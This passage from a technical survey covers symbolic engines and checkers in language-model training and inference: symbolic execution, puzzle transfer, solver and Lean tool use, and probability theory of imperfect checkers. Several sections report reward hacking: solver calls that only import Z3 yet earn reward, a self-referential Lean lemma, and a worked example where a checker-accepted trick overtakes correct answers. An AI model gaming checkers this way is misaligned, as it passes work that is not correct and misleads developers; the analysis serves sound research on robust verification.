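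With these explanations in the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-3B predicted the output of short functions correctly 68.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 48.5% to 75.5%. Reinforcement learning on output prediction can provide part of this advantage. When the team also used it, the explanations added only 4.0 points for the larger model and 9.3 for the smaller one on one set of competition programs. A model that can predict outputs can estimate whether its own code passes a test without running it, which is useful when a sandbox is slow or hard to set up.

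Running a program on particular inputs tests only those inputs. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and tracks the conditions under which the program takes each path. For example, a C program that subtracts 2 from an unsigned integer until it reaches 0 stops for every even number, but an odd number wraps round past 0 and the program never stops. Test runs with only even numbers would miss this.

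In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) ran the symbolic execution engine Soteria on about a million C files and got roughly 34,000 usable records. In 3,208 of them, Soteria had proved that an error occurs on every possible input. The team trained Qwen3-8B on these for about ten minutes, then asked it whether programs had properties such as memory safety.

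| Model | Violations detected (%) | Sound programs recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no written reasoning | 49.4 | 90.7 |
| Trained on error records, no written reasoning | 56.7 | Not given here |
| Trained on error records, with written reasoning | 67.3 | 78.0 |

Written reasoning alone did not help the untrained model, which found 48.0% of violations when it reasoned in writing. The drop on sound programs came entirely from answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, and among finished answers the model recognised sound programs about as often as before. Users get no verdict from the unfinished answers, so the net gain in accuracy was only 2.7 points.

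The selection of records mattered more than their number. Training on all 34,000 records made the model worse, as did training on only the source code of the 3,208 programs. The records mostly concern memory errors and overflows, but detection also improved for properties Soteria does not check, such as whether a program terminates.

### Transfer from generated puzzles to other tasks

Puzzles such as Sudoku are easy to generate and have reliable checkers, but few people need a model to solve them. Their value in training therefore depends on whether they improve the model's performance on other tasks. Puzzles made up 15% of the attempts in ServiceNow's training of Apriel-Reasoner, and Pardinas and colleagues took some of the puzzles from SynLogic.

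The cleanest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and code, with and without SynLogic puzzles, for the same number of steps:

| Test | Without puzzles (%) | With puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (logic with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
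| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 |

The gains are large on tests that resemble the puzzles and 1 to 2.5 points on other tests. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model trained with puzzles also saw less mathematics and code, so even a small gain there is evidence that the puzzles help.

Comparisons with the base model look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Puzzle training alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 64.6% to 71.8% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. The standard instruction-tuned version scores 76.4%, and also does better on BBEH, with 12.4% against the puzzle-trained model's 8.0%. Some of the improvement over the base model may come from practice in following instructions and giving answers in the required form.

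Results from Stojanovski and colleagues vary by subject and model. Training Qwen2.5-3B on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, while training it on logic lowered its games score by 0.8 points. Training on either algebra or games lowered scores on ARC, a test of visual patterns, by about 2 points. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the established MATH benchmark, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1, which could be due to chance. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

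The kind of puzzle used in training also affects results. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) compares training on an existing puzzle collection with training on an automatically evolved version of it, using nearly equal numbers of puzzles and the same number of training steps. Training on the evolved puzzles led to scores that were 5.5 points higher on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and 4.9 points higher on AIME 2025, but only 0.9 points higher on BBEH. When the researchers mixed generated tasks into mathematics training, the effects differed by task type. The researchers suggest that ARC-style pattern matching may interfere with the step-by-step work that mathematics requires.

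Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report the strongest evidence that training on puzzles transfers to difficult mathematics. They point out that earlier studies either included mathematics in the training or mostly measured a single attempt per problem, which can't separate new ability from greater reliability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on four kinds of puzzle, with no mathematics after the starting checkpoint, and counted how many of 100 olympiad-level problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The base model solved 16. Fine-tuning on puzzle solutions raised this to 23 and reinforcement learning to 29. A variant that gave extra reward for unusual correct solutions reached 36.

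The team also classified the passages in the model's reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of the tentative proposing and backtracking, which may explain why it helped on problems where the first approach fails.

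The fine-tuning examples were solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model that puzzle checkers had filtered. The first gain of 7 points may therefore reflect habits that DeepSeek's model had learned from other subjects, including mathematics. The later gains came from reinforcement learning on puzzles alone, and each amounted to six or seven problems out of 100. On a second set of 123 competition problems, the full method scored only 3.3 points higher than fine-tuning alone.

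## Experiments with engines called as tools while the model answers

When a user asks a question, a model can send a calculation or a proof check to an engine and read the result before answering. This differs from scoring attempts or filtering examples, which engines do before anyone uses the model. How much a tool call helps depends partly on the model, which must write input that the engine accepts and that matches the problem.

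### One tool call, step by step

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to run Python in the middle of its reasoning. One of their example problems is to find the greatest four-digit number N for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a number divisible by 7, then divide N by 1,000 and add the quotient to the remainder.

The model begins in ordinary text. It then writes a marker that opens a block of code, a short program that tries the possible digits from the highest down, and a closing marker. When the closing marker appears, the software running the model pauses it, extracts the program and sends it to a sandbox, where the program prints N = 5694. The software places this output between two further markers, adds it to the text and lets the model continue. The model reads the number like any other text and answers 5 + 694 = 699.

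Before reinforcement learning, the model had worked through the same problem without code and answered 5624. That number has the property, but it isn't the greatest one that does. A correct program that tries every candidate would find the greatest.

Error messages come back the same way. On a problem about coins, the model wrote a program that called an undefined function. Python's error message went into the context, and the model rewrote the program to include the definition, although Feng and colleagues had given it no examples of repairing code.

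Pausing for a tool call adds little computation for the model, because it keeps its stored calculations for the earlier text (the KV cache) and only has to process the new output.

The format of a tool call can itself cause failures. In the common JSON format, for instance, every quotation mark and line break inside a program must be escaped, and one omission can make the call invalid. *DeepSeek-V4* instead passes text exactly as written between XML-like tags, and DeepSeek reports that this reduces tool-call errors. V4 also keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation that involves tools. Its predecessor discarded that reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to reconstruct the state of the task.

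### Why tool output stays out of the training loss

Like the K2 Team, Feng and colleagues mask tool output from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would teach the model to write output such as "N = 5694" itself instead of calling Python. Training on a failed attempt would make that output less probable, even if the calculation was right and the error came later.

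*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these tokens are generally masked because they do not reflect the model's decisions. Masking removes them from the loss but leaves them in the context, so the model can still learn how to respond to them.

*Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the mask, using several tools, including search and Python. The reward soon collapsed to −1 and stayed there. Earlier work with a single tool had not found this collapse, and *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

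### From prompted calls to trained ones

The first systems of this kind relied on prompting. PAL and Program of Thoughts, both from late 2022, had the model write its solution as a program and used Python to run it. Logic-LM applied the idea to solvers in 2023. The model translated a puzzle into formal constraints, and Z3 solved them in a single query. Later systems returned the solver's output to the model for several rounds of correction. Sun and Meel point out that such methods depend on what the model learned about solvers in pre-training, which makes them vulnerable to programming errors.

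Feng and colleagues trained a model to use code when solving mathematics problems. They first took written solutions, replaced the manual calculations with code and its output, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that ended in the right answer. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward for code that ran.

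The model could choose when to call Python, and by the end of training about 98% of its answers to competition problems contained code. Its programs had grown nearly five times as long and came earlier in the answer, while the average answer had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

### Translating a puzzle into constraints

To use a solver, the model has to translate the whole problem into constraints, a difficulty that a calculation in Python often avoids. If the model omits or reverses a constraint, the solver gives a correct answer to a different problem.

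Sun and Meel built SAT-RL around this step. The puzzles they used for reinforcement learning come from SAT-Bench, in which a language model turned each part of a logical formula into a sentence. The question is whether all the sentences can be true together. Since the original formula is known, a program can compare it with the one written by the model being trained.

They used solvers at all three places. For the training data, solver programs computed or checked the answers to puzzles of 16 kinds, such as Sudoku and graph colouring. This produced 1,260 examples for supervised fine-tuning, each with a working solver program. As tools, the model could call Z3 and four other packages. For the reward, Z3 compared the model's formula P with the original formula T by searching for an assignment that satisfies

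(P ∧ ¬T) ∨ (¬P ∧ T),

which means an assignment that makes one formula true and the other false. If Z3 returns `unsat`, the formulas are equivalent.

This comparison concerns meaning, so the wording of the constraints can differ. In one puzzle, let c stand for "Clara's experiment succeeds", b for "Ben's succeeds" and a for "Anna's succeeds". The four conditions are

(c ∨ ¬a), (c ∨ ¬b), (¬c ∨ ¬b) and (c ∨ b).

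The model left out the first condition and still earned full marks, because the second and fourth conditions together force c to be true, and the first then holds whatever is true of Anna.

The model earns 1 point for an equivalent formula and another for a correct final answer. It earns 0.1 for a parseable answer and another 0.1 if its final solver call runs and uses the package chosen for that puzzle. For correctness, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores slightly less than −1, so a blind guess on a yes-or-no question scores slightly less on average than "I don't know".

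These are the percentages of correct answers on 525 test puzzles. The ReTool baseline can also call tools, but its reward covers only the format, the final answer and whether the code runs:

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| ReTool baseline | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| SAT-RL, fine-tuning only | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| SAT-RL, complete | 85.4 | 97.2 |

The untrained models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because they ignored the required answer format. Fewer than 20% of the 9B model's answers could be read. Comparing SAT-RL with the ReTool baseline is therefore more informative than comparing it with the untrained models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, but Sun and Meel don't report whether those models could call a solver.

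Removing parts of the method from the 9B model shows what the equivalence check adds:

| Version | Correct answers (%) | Equivalent formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| Without a required solver package | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Without fine-tuning first | 54.9 | 48.1 |

Without the equivalence reward, roughly a tenth of the answers must have been right despite a wrong formula, which can easily happen when the answer is yes or no. Some solver calls also no longer solved anything. One only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so, and it still received the 0.1 points for running. Removing the requirement to use a particular package made little difference on these puzzles, but the model then sent more than 99% of its calls to Z3, and its score on Enigmata, a collection of unfamiliar puzzles, fell from 59.9% to 52.7%.

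The untrained 9B model scored 33.9% on Enigmata and the ReTool baseline scored 47.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%, well ahead of SAT-RL, so the small model's lead on SAT-Bench is specific to the kind of puzzle it trained on.

One Enigmata puzzle involves placing stars on a grid, with exactly one in every row and column. The model's first program required a star in each row but mistakenly forbade stars in all cells. The solver returned `unsat`, which was correct for that program. The puzzle was guaranteed to have a solution, so the model concluded that its constraints were wrong and fixed them. If the question had been whether a solution exists, `unsat` would not have revealed the mistake, and the model might well have answered "no".

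### Programs that satisfy the solver and prove nothing

Most questions don't come with an original formula to compare against. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use Z3 on questions without one, and needed other ways to detect worthless programs.

In the earlier example, engineers have access and Alex is an engineer. As in PROOF-R1, Z3 confirms that Alex has access by returning `unsat` for the premises plus the claim that Alex does not. If the program also includes, by mistake, the premise that Alex is not an engineer, its premises contradict each other. Z3 then returns `unsat` whatever claim is added, so the same program would "prove" that Alex has no access. Z3 would also return `unsat` for a program that contains an unrelated contradiction and never mentions Alex.

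Sequent-Prover therefore also requires Z3 to return `sat` for the premises alone, which shows that they are consistent. It checks for trivial programs and measures how much of the question appears in the program.

The training data came from a larger set of attempts by a teacher model that had access to Z3 but not to the answers. The team sorted them into three groups:

- Gold attempts reached the right answer and contained a solver program that passed the checks.
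- Silver attempts reached the right answer with weak support from the solver.
- Rejected attempts had a wrong answer, a broken program or some other fault.

The models were first trained to imitate the gold attempts, then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better attempt in a pair more probable and the worse one less probable. The better attempt was always gold and the worse one was silver or rejected, so the models were trained to avoid giving a correct answer with an empty program.

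As in SAT-RL, Z3 is used in the data, the scoring and the tool calls, but here the scoring happens offline. Z3's verdicts are used to help select which attempts enter the training set, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The team tested models of three sizes on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each:

| Model | Correct per attempt (%) | All four correct (%) | Solver calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
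|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before | 85.6 | 64.1 | 4.10 | 18,970 |
| 4B, after | 97.0 | 91.7 | 2.52 | 12,720 |
| 9B, before | 94.8 | 85.8 | 3.41 | 15,690 |
| 9B, after | 97.7 | 93.4 | 2.34 | 11,850 |
| 27B, before | 99.1 | 97.7 | 1.90 | 9,510 |
| 27B, after | 99.5 | 98.6 | 1.58 | 6,780 |

The gains shrink as the models get larger, because the 27B model had almost no room to improve on these tests. Most of the 4B model's gain is in reliability. Before training, it solved 97.0% of the problems at least once in four attempts; after training, it solved 97.0% in a single attempt. The share of its solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%.

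Taking more samples from the untrained model was a poor substitute for training. With 16 attempts per problem, it found the right answer at least once on 91.1% of 180 separate problems, using about 444,000 tokens per problem. The trained model reached 94.8% with four attempts and 67,000 tokens.

It is less clear how much the checks against empty programs contributed. In a comparison on five hard benchmarks, a 4B model that imitated only final answers scored 40.7% per attempt, against 58.5% for one that imitated whole gold attempts. Removing the checks for trivial and ungrounded programs lowered the score only to 58.3%. Adding DPO gave 60.3%, while continuing to imitate gold attempts with the same amount of compute gave 59.1%. Most of the improvement came from imitating the examples of solver use. The checks may still make the programs better evidence for an answer, even if they barely affect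 accuracy.

In all of these comparisons, the model has Z3 both before and after training, so they measure the effect of the training but not the value of the solver itself. On the benchmarks that test medical or general knowledge, the model has to supply the facts as premises, and Z3 can only check whether the answer follows from them.

Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can certify that a program preserves the meaning of a question. The same limit applies to commercial products such as Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock, which turn a company's written rules into formal logic and test a model's answers against them. A wrong translation of either the rule or the answer can undermine the verdict, even if the solver is reliable.

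### Working with Lean's feedback

Formal theorem proving avoids part of this problem because the Lean statement is fixed before the model starts, and the kernel checks the proof against it. The difficulty is writing a long proof without an error.

In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, Lean as a tool for working on such proofs. Unlike AlphaProof's test-time training, their method does not change the model's weights. They tested it on Lean-IMO-Bench, which contains 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts formalised by hand, split equally into Basic and Advanced sets.

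LEAP first asks the model for a proof in ordinary language and a translation into Lean, then returns the compiler's errors so the model can revise. If this fails, the model proposes simpler lemmas and proves the theorem from them, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way, splitting it further if necessary.

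It stores all the statements in a graph. A theorem may have several alternative plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only if all its lemmas are proved. A lemma that appears in two plans has to be proved only once.

LEAP solved 83.3% of the Basic problems and 56.7% of the Advanced ones in two runs, or 70% overall. Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10%, which is consistent with the average success rate of a single attempt, 4.6% on the Basic set and 0.2% on the Advanced set. With 128 separate attempts at each problem, Gemini solved 20.0% of the Basic set and 3.3% of the Advanced set, or about 12% overall, and LEAP's overall rate is nearly six times that.

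When the team gave Gemini a correct proof in ordinary language and asked it only to translate the proof into formal language, its score over 128 attempts did not change. This suggests that a lack of mathematical insight was not the main obstacle.

The comparisons on LEAP's parts give some idea of where the improvement came from:

| Method with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic (%) | Advanced (%) |
|---|---|---|
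| 128 separate attempts, no feedback | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| One attempt, up to 20 revisions with Lean's errors | 36.6 | Not reported |
| Lemmas, without sharing between plans | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| Complete LEAP | 83.3 | 56.7 |

Feedback alone nearly doubled the Basic score with far fewer attempts. Splitting theorems into lemmas brought an even larger gain, but the methods didn't receive equal amounts of computation. Some of the gain may therefore come from more work on each problem, as with Leanstral's growing token budgets.

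Feedback helps a model only if the model can use it. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover with 32 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the Basic problems with 128 separate attempts but only 6.6% with up to 20 revisions. Kung and colleagues attribute the difference to general skills such as interpreting errors and keeping track of a long task. How an agent organises the work also matters. Another agent, Numina-Lean-Agent, solved about 33% of the whole benchmark with the same Gemini model and 60% in its usual configuration with Claude Opus 4.5.

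Lean cannot check whether a plan is useful, so LEAP has a language model review the proposed lemmas. On the slowest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, LEAP succeeded within two runs with this reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, the model expanded the definitions in a goal, then contracted them and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted the plan because a statement follows from itself. This failure resembles the empty solver program, but it wastes time instead of producing a false proof. The evidence for the reviewer comes from this one problem.

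With the reviewer, LEAP proved all 12 Putnam problems in a reported total of 822 minutes. Gemini had solved none of them in 128 attempts without feedback. LEAP remained weak at geometry, proving only one of six Basic problems and one of eight Advanced ones. Kung and colleagues note that olympiad geometry is hard to express in Lean without special libraries.

### Scores with and without an interpreter

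Ideally, a test of what Python contributes would run the same model on the same questions with and without the interpreter, changing nothing else. Published comparisons rarely do exactly this.

Feng and colleagues come close. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-32B to reason only in text, with its own set of demonstrations and more than twice as many steps of reinforcement learning. The test was AIME, an American mathematics competition, and they averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

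| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in text only (1,080 steps) | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Demonstrations with Python, no reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Trained with Python (400 steps) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The two fully trained copies differ by 27 points in one year's contest and by less than 13 in the other, or about eight and four of the 30 problems in each year's contest. Access to Python without practice was not enough to produce this difference, because the copy that had only seen demonstrations could also call Python and did no better than the text-only model. Because the two fully trained copies differed in both training and tools, the table shows the combined value of training with Python and using it, not how far the ReTool model's score would fall if someone switched the interpreter off.

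Feng and colleagues quote an older result that comes closer to isolating the effect of tool use. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 when it reasoned in text and 40.0% when it reasoned with tools, a difference of three problems.

AIME also suits an interpreter unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can often find it by trying all the possibilities. Newer models leave less room for such gains. In Sun and Meel's test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 before its SAT-RL training and 88.3% after.

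Developers of large models often publish scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 37.7% without tools and 48.2% with them. The 10.5-point difference may not come from Python alone, because the model could also search the web. The evaluation with tools also allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context, compared with 384,000 tokens without tools. Which tool helps may depend on the question, such as search for one about a rare inscription or Python for one about an integral.

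The gap also varies widely between models. In DeepSeek's comparison of six models, tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 7.2 points and Kimi K2.6's by 17.6. Gemini scored highest without tools, and Kimi scored highest with them. Differences in search skill could account for much of this variation. To separate the effects of search and Python, a developer would also have to report a score with each tool alone, under the same limits on steps and context.

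### Dedicated symbolic tools against models

All these experiments measure how much an engine adds to a language model. When a problem is already in formal language, researchers can also test whether the model improves on the engine alone.

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared the two on program synthesis, which means producing a program automatically from a formal specification. They chose a strong symbolic tool for each of four kinds of task and ran it against GPT-5 and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Every answer from the models had to pass a symbolic checker:

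| Task | Problems | Solved by symbolic tool | Solved by GPT-5 | Solved by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that react to inputs over time | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Functions built from permitted operations | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions on lists and trees | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

The symbolic tool was far ahead of GPT-5 on controllers, slightly behind it on functions built from permitted operations, and about level with it on the other two kinds of problem. It ran on ordinary processors and was faster than GPT-5 on all four kinds. On controllers, it averaged 4.6 seconds per solved problem, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5.

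The controller result depends partly on notation. GPT-5 wrote its 229 solutions in a readable modelling language. When Egolf and colleagues asked for a low-level circuit format instead, it solved only 150, and 145 of its attempts were not valid files. In both formats, it sometimes reached its limit of about 16,000 tokens before producing an answer.

The models faced other limits. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem at a medium reasoning setting. Qwen could try again until the time ran out, but it got no feedback on why an attempt had failed and often repeated itself. Only 165 of its 1,159 answers on the recursive functions were different. The LEAP results suggest that returning the checker's errors could have improved the results, at least for GPT-5, which has since had several successors. Still, the comparison shows that a 2025 frontier model, working alone, could not generally replace specialised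 search.

The tools and the models also failed on different problems. On the protocols, the two models together solved 17 that the symbolic tool missed, and the tool solved 16 that both models missed. Combined, the three solved 157 of the 171 protocols, while the best of them alone solved 140. For functions built from permitted operations, the combined total was 147 out of 148. A model that calls a synthesis tool, and makes its own attempt when the tool runs out of time, could in principle find both sets of solutions, with the checker rejecting incorrect answers from either.

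## What theory says about imperfect checkers and about tool access

The experiments so far show what engines added in particular set-ups. Simple probability theory shows more generally how a checker's mistakes limit what a user can gain by sampling answers until one passes, and what a developer can gain by training on the checker's verdicts.

### The chance that an accepted attempt is correct

For a given problem, let p be the model's true success rate, t the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and f the false accept rate, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. An attempt is correct and passes with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

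pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that p is 1% and that the checker accepts every correct attempt, so t = 1. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct. If f is 1%, the checker also accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt has only about a 50% chance of being correct. If f is one in a million, the chance is 99.99%. Harder problems need stricter checkers because, when p is small, a tenfold drop in p requires roughly a tenfold drop in f to keep the same confidence.

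More sampling doesn't help with this. Each attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so the chance of at least one acceptance in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches 1. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct does not depend on N. With p = 1%, t = 1 and f = 1%, a user who submits an accepted attempt, if there is one, gets these results:

| Attempts | At least one acceptance | Correct answer submitted | Correct answer with a perfect checker |
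|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 43.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50.3% | nearly 100% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version, in which false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f. The checker therefore looks almost perfect when N is small, and its ceiling shows only when N is large. The paper also notes that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. Running the same tests twice usually gives the same verdict. Two checkers with unrelated errors and f = 1% each would together have f = 0.01%, which would raise the 50% to 99%.

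### Resampling until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for unit tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger test suite as a proxy for correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a strong model is right on its first attempt more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many programs it samples. This was true of several of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

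Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. By the formula, a lower p means that a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong even if f is the same for every model, so the difference would run in the same direction without that assumption.

They also penalized wrong answers. If an accepted wrong answer loses c times what a correct one gains, submitting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), or 80% for c = 4. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation.

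For a single problem, the formula gives no such optimum, because further sampling either always helps or never does. The optimum arises when easy and hard problems are mixed. Suppose half the problems have p = 50% and half have p = 0.1%, with t = 1 and f = 1%. After one attempt at each problem, about 3% of accepted answers are wrong. The easy problems soon have accepted answers, so further sampling mostly adds accepted answers to the hard ones, and 91% of those are wrong. With unlimited sampling, 46% of all accepted answers are wrong.

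Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as oracles that never accept an incorrect proof. This is reasonable for the formal statement, but resampling can't reveal that the original problem was mistranslated into that statement.

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user sets the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the checker's ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when such a checker is used for sampling at inference, the shape of this curve determines accuracy on each problem. Suppose p is 10%. With a lenient threshold where t = 90% and f = 10%, accepted answers are correct half the time and take about 6 attempts on average. With a strict one where t = 20% and f = 0.2%, they are correct 92% of the time but take about 46 attempts. The strict end of the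 curve therefore matters most with a large budget, and tests with a small budget reveal little about it.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a sampling method's loss depends on both the checker's ROC curve and the generator's coverage, meaning how well its samples cover the good answers. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a toy generator that is right half the time, choosing among several attempts works better when a tool rejects more of the wrong ones.

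### The same quantities in training

If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct attempt earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. The expected gap is t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In their simplest model, attempts are either correct or wrong, the error rates are fixed, and groups are large enough to ignore chance. GRPO's normalisation turns the reward gap into an advantage gap of (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The success rate then changes at each step by about

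η · (t − f)/σ · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size. With a perfect checker and p = 25%, (t − f)/σ is 2.31, the distance between the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in the first section's example. With t = 90% and f = 20%, it is 1.45, so learning runs at 63% of full speed. At t = f, learning stops. If f exceeds t, the sign changes and training makes the model worse. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments with simulated errors, accuracy rose at every positive gap, barely moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1.

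The formula also suggests why false acceptances can do more harm than false rejections when the gap t − f is the same. Take a gap of 0.3 and a starting success rate of 12.8%, as in those experiments. A checker that rejects 70% of correct attempts and accepts no wrong ones has a (t − f)/σ of 1.56. One that accepts all correct attempts and 70% of wrong ones has only 0.68, because accepting more often increases σ. The first checker did produce the better model, with 16.0% against 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this with their analysis of late training, but that analysis would predict a better result from the second checker, which has no false rejections. The values above, calculated for the start of training, therefore explain the result better. They still overstate the first checker's advantage, since 73% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no acceptance and give no signal.

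When the gap is positive, this model predicts that p eventually approaches 100%, however noisy the checker. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". Their prediction requires p to be above zero at the start. It also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many GRPO runs include. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with such a penalty, noise lowers the final success rate. In their model, training settles where

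ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + (t − f)/(βσ),

with p₀ the reference model's success rate and β the strength of the penalty. For p₀ = 20% and a strong penalty of β = 1, a perfect checker leads to 68%, and one with t = 90% and f = 20% leads to 51%. With β = 0.1, both end above 99.9%. The theorem is correct, but the loss it describes can be negligible when the penalty is weak.

Real training also has limited computation, so a slower rate can look like a worse outcome. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap caused by simulated errors persisted in two small Qwen2.5 models as attempts per problem increased. This is evidence against the idea that more computation can make up for a poor checker. It tests the equation less directly, because more attempts per problem reduce chance variation without increasing t − f.

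Another result seems to contradict the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, for which t = f, raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer test and in other model families. The model may therefore have already seen the MATH-500 problems, but researchers disagree about the cause.

### Why the false accept rate changes

Because f is an average over the wrong answers the language model currently gives, it can change as training changes those answers. The simple model leaves this out and treats f as a fixed property of the checker.

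Suppose that 20% of attempts are correct, 0.1% use a trick that the checker always accepts, and the rest are wrong in ways that it always rejects. The checker accepts 90% of correct attempts. At the start f is about 0.1%, so the gap is a healthy 0.90. Yet the trick earns 1 and a correct attempt earns only 0.9 on average. In an idealised update that multiplies each behaviour's share by e raised to its average reward and then rescales the shares, training goes as follows:

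| Updates | Correct | Trick | Other wrong answers | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 15.7% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.05% | 96.5% | −0.06 |
| 50 | 57.4% | 42.6% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | −0.10 |
| 80 | 6.3% | 93.7% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | −0.10 |

The checker's false accept rate rises even though its code never changes, because training removes the wrong answers that the checker can catch. Eventually the gap turns negative. A developer who measured the checker only at the start would have expected training to succeed.

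If the checker accepted all correct attempts, the trick would have no advantage over them. The ratio of trick attempts to correct ones would stay at 1 to 200, and accuracy would level off at 99.5%. If the trick had instead started out ten times as common as correct answers, accuracy would level off at about 9%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random checker errors, whose chance depends only on whether the attempt is correct, from systematic ones, which also depend on what the attempt contains. A checker that accepts any answer with a certain keyword makes systematic errors. Only systematic errors have a pattern the model can learn. To predict their effect, the paper averages the true advantage over all attempts that contain the keyword, which shows whether such attempts tend to be better or worse than others. In the arithmetic experiments, a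 common keyword associated with worse attempts led to collapse, while one associated with better attempts led to a plateau. Rare keywords associated with worse attempts tended to disappear. Neither the initial error rates nor t − f could predict the outcome.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested naturally weak unit tests and found that they did not amplify wrong programs in any of three model families, as the theory predicts when the gap is positive. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, so a good average can hide a bad test suite. Gupta and Joshi write that the field most lacks a comparable theory for errors that a model can learn to exploit under GRPO.

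### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows t and f, the reward r can be replaced by

(r − f)/(t − f).

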